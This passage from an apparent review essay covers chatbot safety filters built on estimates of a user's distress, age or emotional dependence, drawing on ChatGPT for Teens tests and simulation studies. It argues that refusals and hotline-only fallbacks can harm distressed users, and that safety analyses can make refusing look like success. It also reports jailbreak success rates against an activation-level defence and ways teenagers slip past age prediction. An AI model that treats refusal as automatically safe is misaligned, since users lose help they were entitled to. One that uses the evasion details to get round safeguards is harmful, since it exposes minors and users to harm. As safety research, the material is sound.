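The first deployment addressed a mild kind of drift. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024), in *More than Chit-Chat*, found that language models told to make small talk became wordier, more specific and less coherent as a conversation went on. They added an observer to GPT-3.5 and tested the combined system in 50 text conversations. The observer gave the model corrective feedback on 42.4% of its 250 replies and made it rewrite another 5.6%. The replies became more like human small talk on all four measures: length, tone, specificity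 and coherence.

The team then put the system into a small tabletop robot. Of the 25 people who talked to it, 21 complained about the replies from the base model, and 23 praised those from the version with the observer. In a separate evaluation, 100 people watched videos of both versions and rated the one with the observer 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales for qualities such as naturalness. Correcting a model as it talks can therefore keep its style steady. But these tests concerned only style, and the observer scored the model's replies without estimating anything about the user.

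The second system coached autistic adults in small talk at home. Before each session, it used a camera to count the people in the room and a microphone to distinguish live conversation from the television. If it detected several people talking, it skipped the session. Strict overlays ruled out abrupt changes of topic and emotionally intense language, while looser ones adjusted the pace. *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) reports that participants in a week-long study enjoyed the training and made notable progress in starting conversations and making eye contact. The researchers later concluded that the system's most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing. They also found that noise, interruptions and changes of routine made the state of the household hard to estimate, which weakened any claim that the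 system would stay within its limits.

The third deployment is the most relevant to distress. A robot worked on its own for a month in a room where a primary school sends pupils who are angry, panicking or overwhelmed. It could make small talk, lead breathing exercises, prompt pupils to notice their surroundings, or draw and tell stories with them. Each activity had its own observer, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or change activity. The system relied less on pupils' words than on signs such as long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one subject. Ramnauth and colleagues (2026) describe the design and its lessons but give no figures for how quickly pupils calmed down, so their paper cannot show whether the observers helped.

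One of those lessons is that the set of acceptable replies can shrink suddenly as a pupil becomes more upset. Playful or open-ended questions suit a calm pupil but can upset an overwhelmed one further. The robot sometimes had to break rules of politeness, for example by interrupting a pupil who was stuck on a subject. A filter that always required politeness would have blocked these useful responses.

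### Barriers on the model's own activations

Some methods apply the same mathematics to the language model's state instead of the user's. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which places a barrier function on a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it uses to produce its next word.

To learn the barrier, the researchers collected replies that a classifier labelled safe or unsafe and recorded the model's activations at every position in each. They trained small neural networks to give non-negative values for activations from safe replies and at least one negative value for those from unsafe replies. The method checks the barrier at each step as the model writes. If the activations fall outside the learned safe set, the method uses a formula to calculate the smallest change to their movement that satisfies the barrier condition. The correction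 takes about 2.4 milliseconds per word or word fragment.

BarrierSteer works well against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful content out of a model. Across nine types of attack, it reduced the average success rate from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. But an attack that adapts to the defence still succeeded 19.6% of the time on Ministral and 53% on Gemma. Merging 14 separately trained barriers, each for a different category of harm, reduced the share of harmful replies from Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8% to 0.9%.

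Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended idea of safety, and that it covers the activations rather than the text. It does not cover the user's state. The labels describe whether a reply contains harmful content, so a meal plan of 1,200 calories a day would get the same label whether or not the reader is recovering from anorexia. If two users have sent the same messages, the model starts its reply from the same activations, so the barrier cannot distinguish between the users. The method's dynamics also describe how activations change from one word to the next, not how a person reacts to the finished reply.

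*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) also treats dialogue safety as a control problem. Its system rewrites the chatbot's instructions and generates new replies until another model gives one a high enough score for safety and quality. The system's state is 36 numbers describing the prompts, the scores and the progress of the rewriting, so it also controls the chatbot's output without modeling how the user's condition changes.

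Such methods could block text that is harmful to almost anyone, while a filter based on beliefs about the user could handle replies whose safety depends on who that user is.

### When the fallback can do harm

Braking is usually a good fallback for a car because a stopped car won't hit anything. A conversation has no such resting state. If a chatbot refuses to continue or sends only a hotline number, the user's distress keeps changing, and the user may send no more messages that show how.

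A safety analysis can make refusing look like success. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate in the driving test because stopping ended the simulation. A chatbot analysis that counts only harm during the conversation would favour refusals in the same way. If a user closes the window after a refusal and comes to harm an hour later, the analysis would not count it as a failure.

The running example has so far had a good fallback, because the supportive reply harms only 1% of distressed users per turn. Suppose the fallback is instead a stock message with a hotline number, and that it harms 5% of distressed users because some feel dismissed and stop looking for help. Another 30% become steady and 65% remain distressed, while steady users react as they would to a supportive reply. The risk over two turns of this fallback is then

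0.05p + 0.05 × (0.02(1 − p) + 0.65p) = 0.001 + 0.0815p.

The stock message keeps the risk within 1% only if p is at most 0.110, compared with 0.587 for the supportive reply. After one flagged message, p is 0.30 and the stock message's risk is 2.5%. This is still safer than an ordinary reply, but the filter exceeds its risk limit when the user is most likely to need protection.

The 5% is invented, and the studies above do not provide a real figure. Pandya and colleagues argue against refusal with examples involving cars and shopping carts. Tran and colleagues tested their method on attack prompts and standard benchmarks. Ramnauth and colleagues worked with distressed children, but did not report how the children responded to refusals or hotline messages. Refusals and hotline messages could plausibly harm distressed users, but these experiments do not establish that they do.

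The school project provides the nearest evidence. Ramnauth and colleagues found that the calming response was often to say less, with shorter sentences, fewer questions and sometimes silence. They also warn that a well-chosen reply can seem dismissive if it arrives late, and an observer that makes the model rewrite its replies causes delays. But in the small-talk experiment, people described the observer-equipped robot's pauses as thoughtful. Delays may therefore hurt upset users but not relaxed ones.

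Supportive replies can also go wrong. When Ramnauth and colleagues first tested language models on small talk, one model sympathised with a volunteer about balancing work and personal life, then asked what was adding to the stress. The volunteer felt that it was "leading the conversation down a rabbit hole" and intensifying whatever feelings they expressed. In another conversation, a volunteer felt reprimanded when a model gave detailed information about phones. The study had only three volunteers and was not about distress, but the sympathetic reply closely resembles the running example's fallback.

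If the right response depends on how upset the user is, no single message can be the fallback for everyone. The fallback has to be a policy that adapts to the system's belief about the user's state, for example by asking a calm user a question but saying less to an overwhelmed one, so it is vulnerable to the estimator's mistakes. A car can brake without identifying why the traffic has stopped, but a chatbot may need to infer why a user has gone quiet. Some other hidden states allow a simpler fallback, such as giving a user of uncertain age the version meant for teenagers.

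The delusion-language experiment provides some evidence that a chatbot can adapt its replies without ending the conversation. Chatbots that received the user's latest score stopped elaborating on the user's premises. But the users were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how a frightened person would react to the change in tone.

Until someone measures these reactions, a designer can treat the fallback's effects as uncertain and apply the worst-case definition of safety to them. If the candidate models include both the 1% and the 5% rates of harm for the stock message, the filter has to use the 5% rate. Good evidence that the true rate is lower would enlarge the safe set without any change to the chatbot.

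## Age, a hidden state that does not change

Age is the simplest hidden user state to handle, because no reply can change it and the belief about it changes only with new evidence. ChatGPT also already has an age estimator and a fallback.

### How ChatGPT acts on an estimated age

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot with study tools and extra protections. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

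The system estimates age from ordinary account data. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds the user's stated age, which is only one piece of evidence. The system can move an account from the adult version to the teen version even if its owner gave an adult date of birth. The account stays active, and the owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

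This arrangement has the main parts of a safe-set design:

| Part | ChatGPT's version |
|---|---|
| Belief | An estimate of whether the account belongs to someone under 18, which can change with use |
| Threshold | No published number; the safer version applies when OpenAI is "not confident" about age |
| Fallback | ChatGPT for Teens, which limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content promoting unhealthy dieting |
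| Information gathering | A live selfie or an identity document, which an outside company, Persona, checks |

The design restricts replies, not beliefs, so it doesn't penalise the system for finding out that someone is probably a minor.

The identity check provides much stronger evidence of age than anything in the chat history, but it requires the user to give up some privacy. OpenAI mostly lets users choose whether to verify, so an adult whom the system has classified correctly doesn't have to submit a selfie or identity document. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, which makes sense because further conversation can't change it.

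However, the check is much better at correcting the mistake of putting an adult in the teen version than that of putting a minor in the adult version, because only the adult has a reason to verify their age. The same problem arises around a user's eighteenth birthday. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that teenagers get about a week's notice before their protections end. Someone who is still under 18 can verify their age to keep the protections, but a parent can't do it for them.

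A user's age also changes with each birthday. A designer can avoid this complication by treating the date of birth as the hidden state and calculating the user's age from it when needed.

### How often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rates. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says only that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle. The only available figure comes second-hand from Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time.

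That figure should be read alongside the share of adults whom the system restricts by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have ended up in teen mode, but those cases don't establish a rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system restricts 88 of them. Minors then make up 83% of restricted users if the system also restricts 2% of the 900 adults, but only 49% if it restricts 10% of the adults.

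Some outside evidence comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test report by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for sensible use of digital media. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts, during and after school hours, on subjects such as middle-school homework, locker combinations, puberty and needing their parents' permission. Some prompts stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

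A week may be too short for signals such as usage patterns to build up, but a direct statement of age should be strong evidence. If minors are 100 times as likely as adults to write that they are 13, one such message should raise the probability from 10% to 92%. The true ratio may be lower, because adults sometimes write this in fiction or as a joke. Whatever the reason, information that was clear from the conversation available to the model writing the replies did not change which version the user got.

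The test can't show how often this happens among real teenagers. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky also asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out and so have no account history to examine.

### What a calibrated belief guarantees

The error rates are unknown, but probability theory limits how many users a good estimator could ever restrict. The limit applies if the belief is *calibrated*, meaning that among users given a 30% probability of being a minor, 30% are minors, and likewise for every other probability. More exactly, the belief pₙ must be the true probability that the user is a minor, given everything the system has observed by step n.

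Before the next observation o arrives, the expected value of the next belief is

E[pₙ₊₁] = Σₒ Pr(o) · Pr(minor | o) = Σₒ Pr(minor and o) = pₙ,

where every probability takes the earlier evidence as given. The first sum weights each possible new belief by the chance of the observation that would produce it. The second uses the definition of conditional probability. Adding up all the ways in which the user can be a minor then gives back the present belief.

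The probability that a user is a minor is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, the age question from the earlier example, which flags 80% of minors and 10% of adults, flags 170 users. Their probability of being minors rises from 10% to 47%, while for the other 830 it falls to 2.4%. The average over all 1,000 is still 10%.

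Now let p₀ be the starting probability, and suppose the system restricts an account as soon as its belief reaches a threshold c. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Freeze each user's belief at the moment of restriction and let everyone else's go on changing. Freezing a martingale leaves its expected value alone, so the average over all users remains p₀.
2. Each restricted user contributes at least c to that average, and nobody contributes less than zero. Therefore c · Pr(restricted) ≤ p₀, which means Pr(restricted) ≤ p₀/c.
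3. When the system restricts a user, the probability that this user is an adult is at most 1 − c. Restricted adults therefore make up at most (1 − c)p₀/c of all users.
4. Adults make up 1 − p₀ of all users, so the share of adults whom the system ever restricts is at most (1 − c)p₀ / (c(1 − p₀)).

With 10% minors and c = 0.5, the system can restrict at most 0.1/0.5 = 20% of all users. At most half of those restricted, or 10% of all users, are adults. Since adults make up 90% of users, the system can restrict at most about 11% of adults. This limit doesn't depend on the number of messages, so it holds however long people use the chatbot.

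A higher threshold protects more adults:

| Threshold c | Most users ever restricted | Most adults ever restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 1.2% |

The true numbers can be well below these limits, because a belief often moves past the threshold rather than stopping exactly at it. At c = 0.5, if the system could repeat the age question indefinitely, with independent errors each time, it would eventually restrict every minor but only about 3% of adults.

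No such limit applies to distress, because a steady user in the running example can become distressed at any turn. The expected probability of distress therefore rises from 0 to 0.05 after a single ordinary reply. Over a long enough conversation, even a perfectly calibrated system could eventually restrict every user.

The limit for age covers only adults restricted by mistake. A system that gathered no evidence would leave every user at 10% and restrict nobody, which would satisfy the limit but leave all 100 minors unrestricted.

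### Restricting users until they seem adult

A designer who worries more about missing minors can reverse the rule, restricting everyone at first and lifting the restrictions for a user when the probability that they are a minor is low enough. Google's *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* describes something close to this for services such as YouTube and Google Play. Google applies baseline protections until it is confident that the user is an adult. If someone declares that they are 18 or older, Google runs their account information through a model to confirm the claim. It lists the account's age, activity and any forms of payment among the signals.

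The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake, lifting restrictions for minors. Suppose the system lifts a user's restrictions once the probability that the user is a minor falls to 1%. Then at most 1% of the unrestricted users are minors. Even if all 900 adults are unrestricted, at most nine minors are too, or 9% of minors. But this rule doesn't limit how many adults stay restricted. If the evidence is weak, all 900 might, unless they verify their age.

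In practice the two rules can be hard to tell apart. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* describes changing a user's settings when its tools estimate that the user might be under 18, which sounds more like restricting on suspicion. OpenAI's promise to default to the safer version when it has incomplete information resembles Google's European rule. Yet the accounts that the Youth AI Safety Institute registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version throughout, without age verification. OpenAI may treat a stated adult age as enough evidence, in which case a teenager can avoid the default by giving a false age once.

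### Why a real estimator can exceed the limits

Both limits assume the age estimator is calibrated, but an estimator trained on past accounts may not be. It can then violate the limits even when its average error rates are exactly right.

Suppose a fifth of adults are teachers, parents of teenagers or other people whose conversations look like a teenager's. A detector flags 45% of their messages and 1.25% of other adults' messages, so it still flags 10% overall. The system treats every result as independent evidence, multiplying the odds by 8 after a flag and by 0.22 otherwise. The odds therefore grow in the long run for anyone whose messages are flagged more than 42% of the time. The system will eventually restrict all the adults in this group, who alone make up 20% of adults, well over the 11% limit. It would have classified them much better if it had learned that flags tend to cluster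 in the same people's messages.

An estimator can also fail by discarding earlier evidence. If it scores each account every month using only that month's activity, each month's scores may be calibrated, but the sequence is not a martingale. If an adult has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold each month, independently of other months, about 30% of adults will cross it at least once in three years. Calibration methods can correct any single month's scores but would not fix this problem. OpenAI's help page warns that predictions can change over time but doesn't explain how the system combines old evidence with new.

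A wrong starting probability does less damage to adults. Moving a user from 10% to the 50% threshold for restriction takes evidence that multiplies the odds of being a minor by nine. If the system measures that evidence correctly, at most one adult in nine will ever produce it, whatever the true share of minors. But a wrong starting probability does change how likely a restricted user is to be a minor. If only 2% of users were minors, the system could restrict up to 109 adults for every 20 minors, so a user at the 50% threshold might have only a 16% chance of being a minor.

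A rule like Google's is also vulnerable to teenagers who deliberately imitate adults. A teenager who wants the adult version can avoid mentioning school and stay off the service during lessons. The limit on released minors holds only if the estimator already accounts for how often teenagers do this.

### When the belief is right but the fallback fails

The Youth AI Safety Institute registered most of its test accounts with an age of 13 to 17. The system did not have to estimate age for these accounts, so the institute could examine the fallback separately from the estimator.

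The fallback did some things well. On a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie count for restricting, recognised signs of physical danger after purging, and repeatedly told the user to speak to their mother and a paediatrician. The testers found that it generally did not provide methods of self-harm, and it consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay.

It was less reliable at directing users to help. Before the testing began, three child and adolescent psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens:

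| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though the share offering some resource stayed at 88%. For depression, hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, but the experts said none of them needed one.

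Better age prediction could not have improved these results, because the accounts already belonged to declared minors. But the new teen version may not have caused the declines. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Both rounds also used teen accounts, which had some protections before the launch, so comparing the rounds doesn't show whether a teenager in crisis gets better replies from the teen version than from the adult one. A designer would need to compare those two versions to know how much a correct age estimate helps.

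The replies also mostly stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these crisis prompts contained one, often a safety check such as whether the user still felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. One tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. The right advice depends on where the friend is and what has happened to her. The user's age reveals neither, so the fallback also has to handle a second hidden state, the friend's situation, which may be changing by the minute.

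OpenAI can also alert parents to signs of serious risk if their account is linked to their child's. The institute set up more than a dozen new linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Two accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in total. The institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

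That inference rests on very few alerts, and OpenAI disputes the test. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that newly linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not report how many. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

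The testers also found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or subject matter between the teen version's replies to 13-year-olds and its replies to 17-year-olds. On matched mental health prompts, replies became shorter after the launch but harder to read, rising from roughly a US eighth-grade reading level to a tenth-grade level. A 13-year-old in distress might not be able to follow them, though a 17-year-old probably could.

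## Emotional dependence, a hidden state that replies change

Unlike a user's age, emotional dependence on a chatbot may change in response to the chatbot's replies. A safe-set design for dependence must therefore estimate the user's current state and predict how each reply will affect the user. In *Sampling Safe Futures*, Picano and Niyato (2026) present a complete design of this kind and test it on simulated users. The worst-case rule and some of the figures discussed earlier come from another version of the same work, *Shielded Trajectory Sampling*.

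### From using a tool to replacing people

The design takes its scale of dependence from Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*. They use the term "harm creep" for harm that grows as a user becomes more attached, and argue that it comes from more intense use of the product as intended, not from a malfunction. Picano and Niyato turn this process into five stages:

| Stage | Name | What the user does |
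|---|---|---|
| 0 | Instrumental use | Uses the chatbot as a tool |
| 1 | Animating projection | Treats it as having an inner life, for example by naming it |
| 2 | Introjection | Gives it a settled role, such as adviser, and adapts to it |
| 3 | Attention trap | Grows attached, confides in it and lets it spill into daily life |
| 4 | Role displacement | Replaces human relationships with it and adjusts their view of reality around it |

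Stage 4 is the failure set. Users can move down the scale as well as up, since otherwise no reply could help anyone recover.

Starting with practical use is reasonable, since *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support after using it for ordinary tasks. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) divides companion-app users' relationships into only three stages: experimentation, escalation and bonding. The boundaries between stages are therefore partly a modelling choice, and so is the point at which harm begins. Under this design, a deeply attached user at stage 3 still counts as safe.

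The chatbot chooses among five types of reply, and a language model then writes the words. Each type has a *pressure*, which describes how strongly it pushes the user up or down the scale, and a *utility*, which scores how helpful it is:

| Type of reply | Pressure | Utility | Chance of moving up a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Validate neutrally | +1 | 0.80 | 16% |
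| Stay task-oriented | 0 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Challenge claims | −1 | 0.45 | 2.2% |
| Redirect to other people | −2 | 0.25 | 0.8% |

The last column follows from two of the simulation's settings. A task-oriented reply has a 6% chance of moving the user up a stage, and a reinforcing reply is 7.4 times as likely to do so. Each unit of pressure multiplies the chance by the same factor, which must be √7.4, or about 2.7. These are baseline figures, and more susceptible users climb faster and recover more slowly. Protective replies also make recovery more likely.

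Picano and Niyato chose the utilities themselves. They give reinforcing replies the highest score partly because people rate flattering answers as better, but those ratings measure what users like more than what helps them. A declaration of friendship doesn't help someone who wants a train time. If the task-oriented reply had the highest utility, the most helpful reply would not push the user's dependence upward, and much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness would disappear.

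### Which replies pass the check

The system never observes the stage. A separate language model checks each message for four yes-or-no cues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social partner, discloses something vulnerable, or lets it take the place of other people. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the five stages from the chatbot's last reply and the new cues.

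The system keeps a separate belief for each of three candidate models of the user. The models differ in how quickly the user grows more dependent and recovers, and in how the cues relate to the stages. Picano and Niyato suggest storing the estimate in the profile that many assistants already keep between sessions. The estimate would record how dependent the user seems, but not what they said.

To judge a reply, the system considers plans that begin with it. A plan specifies the next few replies, and the fallback (redirecting the user to other people) fills the remaining turns up to the eighth. A plan passes if

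min over θ in Θ of Pr_θ(stage below 4 from turn t to turn t + 8 | b^θ, plan) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Θ is the set of candidate models and b^θ is the belief under model θ. A reply is *admissible* if at least one plan beginning with it passes. The same plan has to pass under all three models, because the system doesn't know which model is right and so can't pick a different plan for each.

For example, suppose the models put the probability of stage 3 at 5%, 9% and 14%. At the baseline rates, a reinforcing reply would have a 2.2%, 4.0% or 6.2% chance of moving the user to stage 4 on the next turn. If the tolerance is 5%, the risk is too high only under the third model, but that is enough to rule the reply out. A validating reply has at most a 2.3% chance of moving the user to stage 4 on the next turn, and may be allowed if later turns add little risk.

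If one of the candidate models is right, an admissible reply leaves at least one way to keep the risk over eight turns within the tolerance. This applies the safety filter's reasoning to beliefs. Admissibility doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will follow the safe plan.

### Checking one continuation instead of thousands

With five types of reply, there are 25 possible two-turn plans but 78,125 seven-turn plans. The system can avoid checking them all by using a *prefix check*. It takes a prefix, which is the opening part of a plan, such as the first reply, then fills every remaining turn with the fallback and checks that single plan. If that plan fails, every other plan with the same opening will fail too.

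This shortcut relies on two assumptions:

- **Ordered transitions.** After the same reply, a user who started at a higher stage is at least as likely to be at or above any given stage as a user who started lower.
- **One most protective reply.** Redirecting the user to other people does more than any other reply to keep them at a low stage, wherever they start and whichever candidate model is right.

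The proof works backwards from the last turn. Under the second assumption, redirecting gives the user the best chance of getting through that turn safely. Under the first, that chance is higher when the user is at a lower stage, so on the turn before, the system should try to leave the user at the lowest stage it can. Redirecting does that too. The same argument applies to each earlier turn, for every belief and every candidate model.

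The first assumption is easy to satisfy in the simulation, where users move at most one stage per turn. It holds if, for every stage, the chance of rising from it and the chance of falling from the stage above add up to no more than 1.

The second is much less plausible for real people. It implies that the chatbot never needs to know a user's stage to protect them, because redirecting is always safest. The estimate matters only for deciding when the chatbot can be more helpful. But a lonely user with nobody to turn to might take redirection as rejection and withdraw further. If so, the check could approve a risky reply by relying on a later redirection that wouldn't work.

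Maeda and Buening argue more generally that safety measures may worsen the harm they are meant to prevent, because they reinforce a chatbot's "value-aligned" personality, which supports attachment. For example, a kindly worded suggestion to call a friend could strengthen the user's bond with the chatbot. They favour outside monitoring and limits on companies' incentives to profit from attachment. Picano and Niyato base their safeguard on Maeda and Buening's account of harm, although it is the kind of technical measure that Maeda and Buening distrust.

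### How the planner chooses

When several replies are admissible, the simplest way to choose is a *myopic shield*, which picks the most helpful one. Suppose the user is known to be at stage 2. At the baseline rates, a reinforcing reply followed by seven turns of redirecting carries a risk of at most about 2.5%, even if the user never moves back down. The shield therefore sends the reinforcing reply, which has a 44% chance of taking the user to stage 3. On the next turn it chooses again and doesn't have to redirect. It can keep using up its safety margin until only the fallback is admissible, or no reply is.

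Picano and Niyato's planner picks the reply that begins the largest weighted share of possible futures. A future gets more weight if it is likely under a best-estimate model of the user and has a high total utility, and no weight if it reaches stage 4 or comes from an inadmissible plan. The planner may choose a protective reply over a more helpful one because more admissible plans can follow it.

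Adding up all these futures takes too long when plans are long, so the planner uses a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, a neural network trained to produce options in proportion to their weight, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return only the best one. The network builds 64 plans, one reply at a time, and the system counts how often each reply comes first. In tests, it found 97% of the plans with at least half the weight of the best plan. The admissibility check removes unsafe plans before the network can choose them, so a poorly trained network would make worse choices but could not bypass the check. For two-turn plans, the system could list all 25.

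### Where the simulated users came from

The simulated conversations contain no text. In each one, a user starts at stage 0. On each of 30 turns, the program randomly draws the user's next stage and cues, using probabilities based on the type of reply. The results therefore depend on those probabilities.

The factor of 7.4 comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 19 users reporting psychological harm. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The simulation applies this figure in the other direction, to the user's response to the chatbot.

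The simulation also needs a rate of recovery, and it assumes that a reply's influence fades over eight turns. The source cited for this, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), modelled how users and chatbots influenced each other's delusional statements, again in the logs of 19 people. The chatbot's accumulated influence on the user remained detectable for eight messages, but the influence of a single reply halved in less than one message, so only about a thousandth of it would remain after eight. The study also concerned delusion, which can develop without emotional dependence.

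Picano and Niyato chose the 6% chance of moving up after a task-oriented reply themselves because they found no published value. This rate makes users change quickly. If we read the eight-turn recovery as a one-in-eight chance of moving down each turn, about 3% of users with baseline susceptibility would reach stage 4, where they replace their friends with the AI, within 30 turns of purely task-oriented replies. That share seems implausibly high for 30 answers about topics like recipes or spreadsheets.

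An error in the 7.4 figure would also weaken the fallback. With the same recovery rate, a user at stage 3 has about a 4% risk of reaching stage 4 during eight turns of redirecting. If reinforcing replies were only twice as likely as task-oriented ones to move users up, redirecting replies would be half as likely as task-oriented ones to do so, instead of about an eighth as likely. The risk would then be about 15%, and no reply could meet a 5% tolerance. The candidate models vary the user's susceptibility and recovery by up to 25%, which is too little to cover an error that large.

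Language models also supplied the evidence for the cues. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1,500 messages, 100 for each combination of stage and susceptibility. Three small language models looked for cues in the messages, and each one's readings shaped one candidate model of the user. The simulated users followed a fourth language model's readings, so none of the candidates was exactly right. This makes the test fairer, but the variation comes only from different language models reading text that another language model wrote.

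The true stage of each message was the stage Qwen had been told to portray. One message labelled as stage 1 is a question about whether to visit a museum or see a film, and nothing obvious separates it from stage 0. A separate model identified the stage correctly for 45% of the messages it judged, compared with 20% by chance, and was within one stage for 83%. Two of the cue readers agreed least about whether the chatbot was displacing other people, the cue closest to the failure set.

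Picano and Niyato used generated messages because they knew of no public dataset that labels messages by stage and type of user. Their results therefore don't show how well the system would estimate a real person's dependence.

The simulation also assumes that the chatbot can produce whichever type of reply the planner selects. Picano and Niyato had Qwen write one example of each of the five types in response to the same lonely message. The task-oriented reply, the challenge and the redirection all suggested talking to a friend, yet the simulation treats these three types as having quite different effects. Long conversations may blur the types further. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's delusional statements influenced its own later messages for longer than they influenced the user's. A chatbot that had been affectionate for an hour might likewise have trouble switching to the type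 of reply the planner selected.

### Results with a 5% tolerance

With a 5% tolerance, the policies differed widely in how often users reached stage 4:

| Policy | Conversations reaching stage 4 |
|---|---|
| Always give the most helpful reply | 99.8% |
| Imitate deployed chatbots | 67.7% |
| Myopic shield | 6.3% |
| Message-only filter | 2.7% |
| Planner with two-turn plans | 2.7% |
| Planner with seven-turn plans | 0.2% |

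The first result follows almost directly from the settings, because the reply with the highest utility also has the highest pressure. The second policy validates users on about 70% of turns, close to the 67.7% rate of flattery that Moore and colleagues found. They studied people who reported harm, so their rate is not an estimate for ordinary chatbot users.

The planner's advantage over the myopic shield is more informative, because both use the same admissibility check. It suggests that how a system chooses among permitted replies can matter as much as which replies it permits. The message-only filter complicates this conclusion, because it did as well as the two-turn planner with no memory or long-term plan. It blocks a reply only if the reply could lead to stage 4 on the next turn.

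The filter benefits from the simulation's rule that users move only one stage at a time. They can reach stage 4 only from stage 3, so a filter that recognises stage 3 can intervene at the last moment. If a bereavement or a break-up could move someone up two stages at once, the filter would have no such warning. The filter also lets users get close to stage 4. In *Sampling Safe Futures*, the average stage kept rising under the filter but fell under the planner after an initial rise. The share of conversations that reach stage 4 doesn't capture this difference, although many people would consider a user at stage 3 worse off than one at stage 1.

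Longer plans reduced harm further, with some loss of utility. This is probably because a two-turn plan assumes six turns of redirecting afterwards, which makes a reinforcing reply look safe now even though the system probably won't redirect for that long. A seven-turn plan assumes only one turn of redirecting, so the planner has to account for the effects of its own later replies.

The low rates of harm also depend on the settings. Picano and Niyato report that with a 10% tolerance and two-turn plans, about 20% of conversations under the planner reached stage 4. The rate can exceed the tolerance without contradicting the guarantee, because repeating an eight-turn check doesn't keep the risk over 30 turns within the same limit, and the simulated users match none of the candidate models. A designer therefore can't read the tolerance as the share of conversations that will end in harm.

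### Low harm despite frequent mistakes

In the runs with a 5% tolerance, the stage to which the system gave the highest probability was wrong on 44% of turns. Harm stayed low partly because the check uses the whole belief. Suppose the belief gives a 60% probability to stage 2 and 40% to stage 3. A system that used only the most probable stage would estimate the risk of a reinforcing reply at about 2.5% and allow it. But at stage 3 the reply carries a 44% risk on the next turn alone. Under the full belief, that makes the risk 0.40 × 44%, or about 18%, so the check rejects the reply.

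The type of mistake matters too. The model that judged Qwen's messages mostly confused neighbouring stages, and mistaking stage 0 for stage 1 does little damage when harm is still several steps away. Requiring all three candidate models to approve a plan adds a further safety margin. Treating a user as more dependent than they are only lowers utility in this simulation, because redirection never hurts anyone. If redirection could drive some users away from help, a system that was wrong this often might cause harm by being too cautious.

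No reply was admissible on 5.1% of turns, an average of about one and a half turns per 30-turn conversation, though some users may have had many such turns and others none. The condition for a plan to pass includes the present turn, so every plan fails if the probability of stage 4 is already above 5% under any one model. A few worrying messages can therefore leave the system without an admissible reply, even if the user has not reached stage 4.

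The set of beliefs with an admissible reply was therefore not invariant. As in the running example, a new message can push the belief out of the set. The system then sends the fallback anyway, which is the best choice under the design's assumptions, but the 5% limit no longer holds. A deployed system would also need to decide whether to do something outside the five types of reply, such as asking the user directly about the other people in their life or bringing in a human reviewer.

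## When a neural network estimates the user's state

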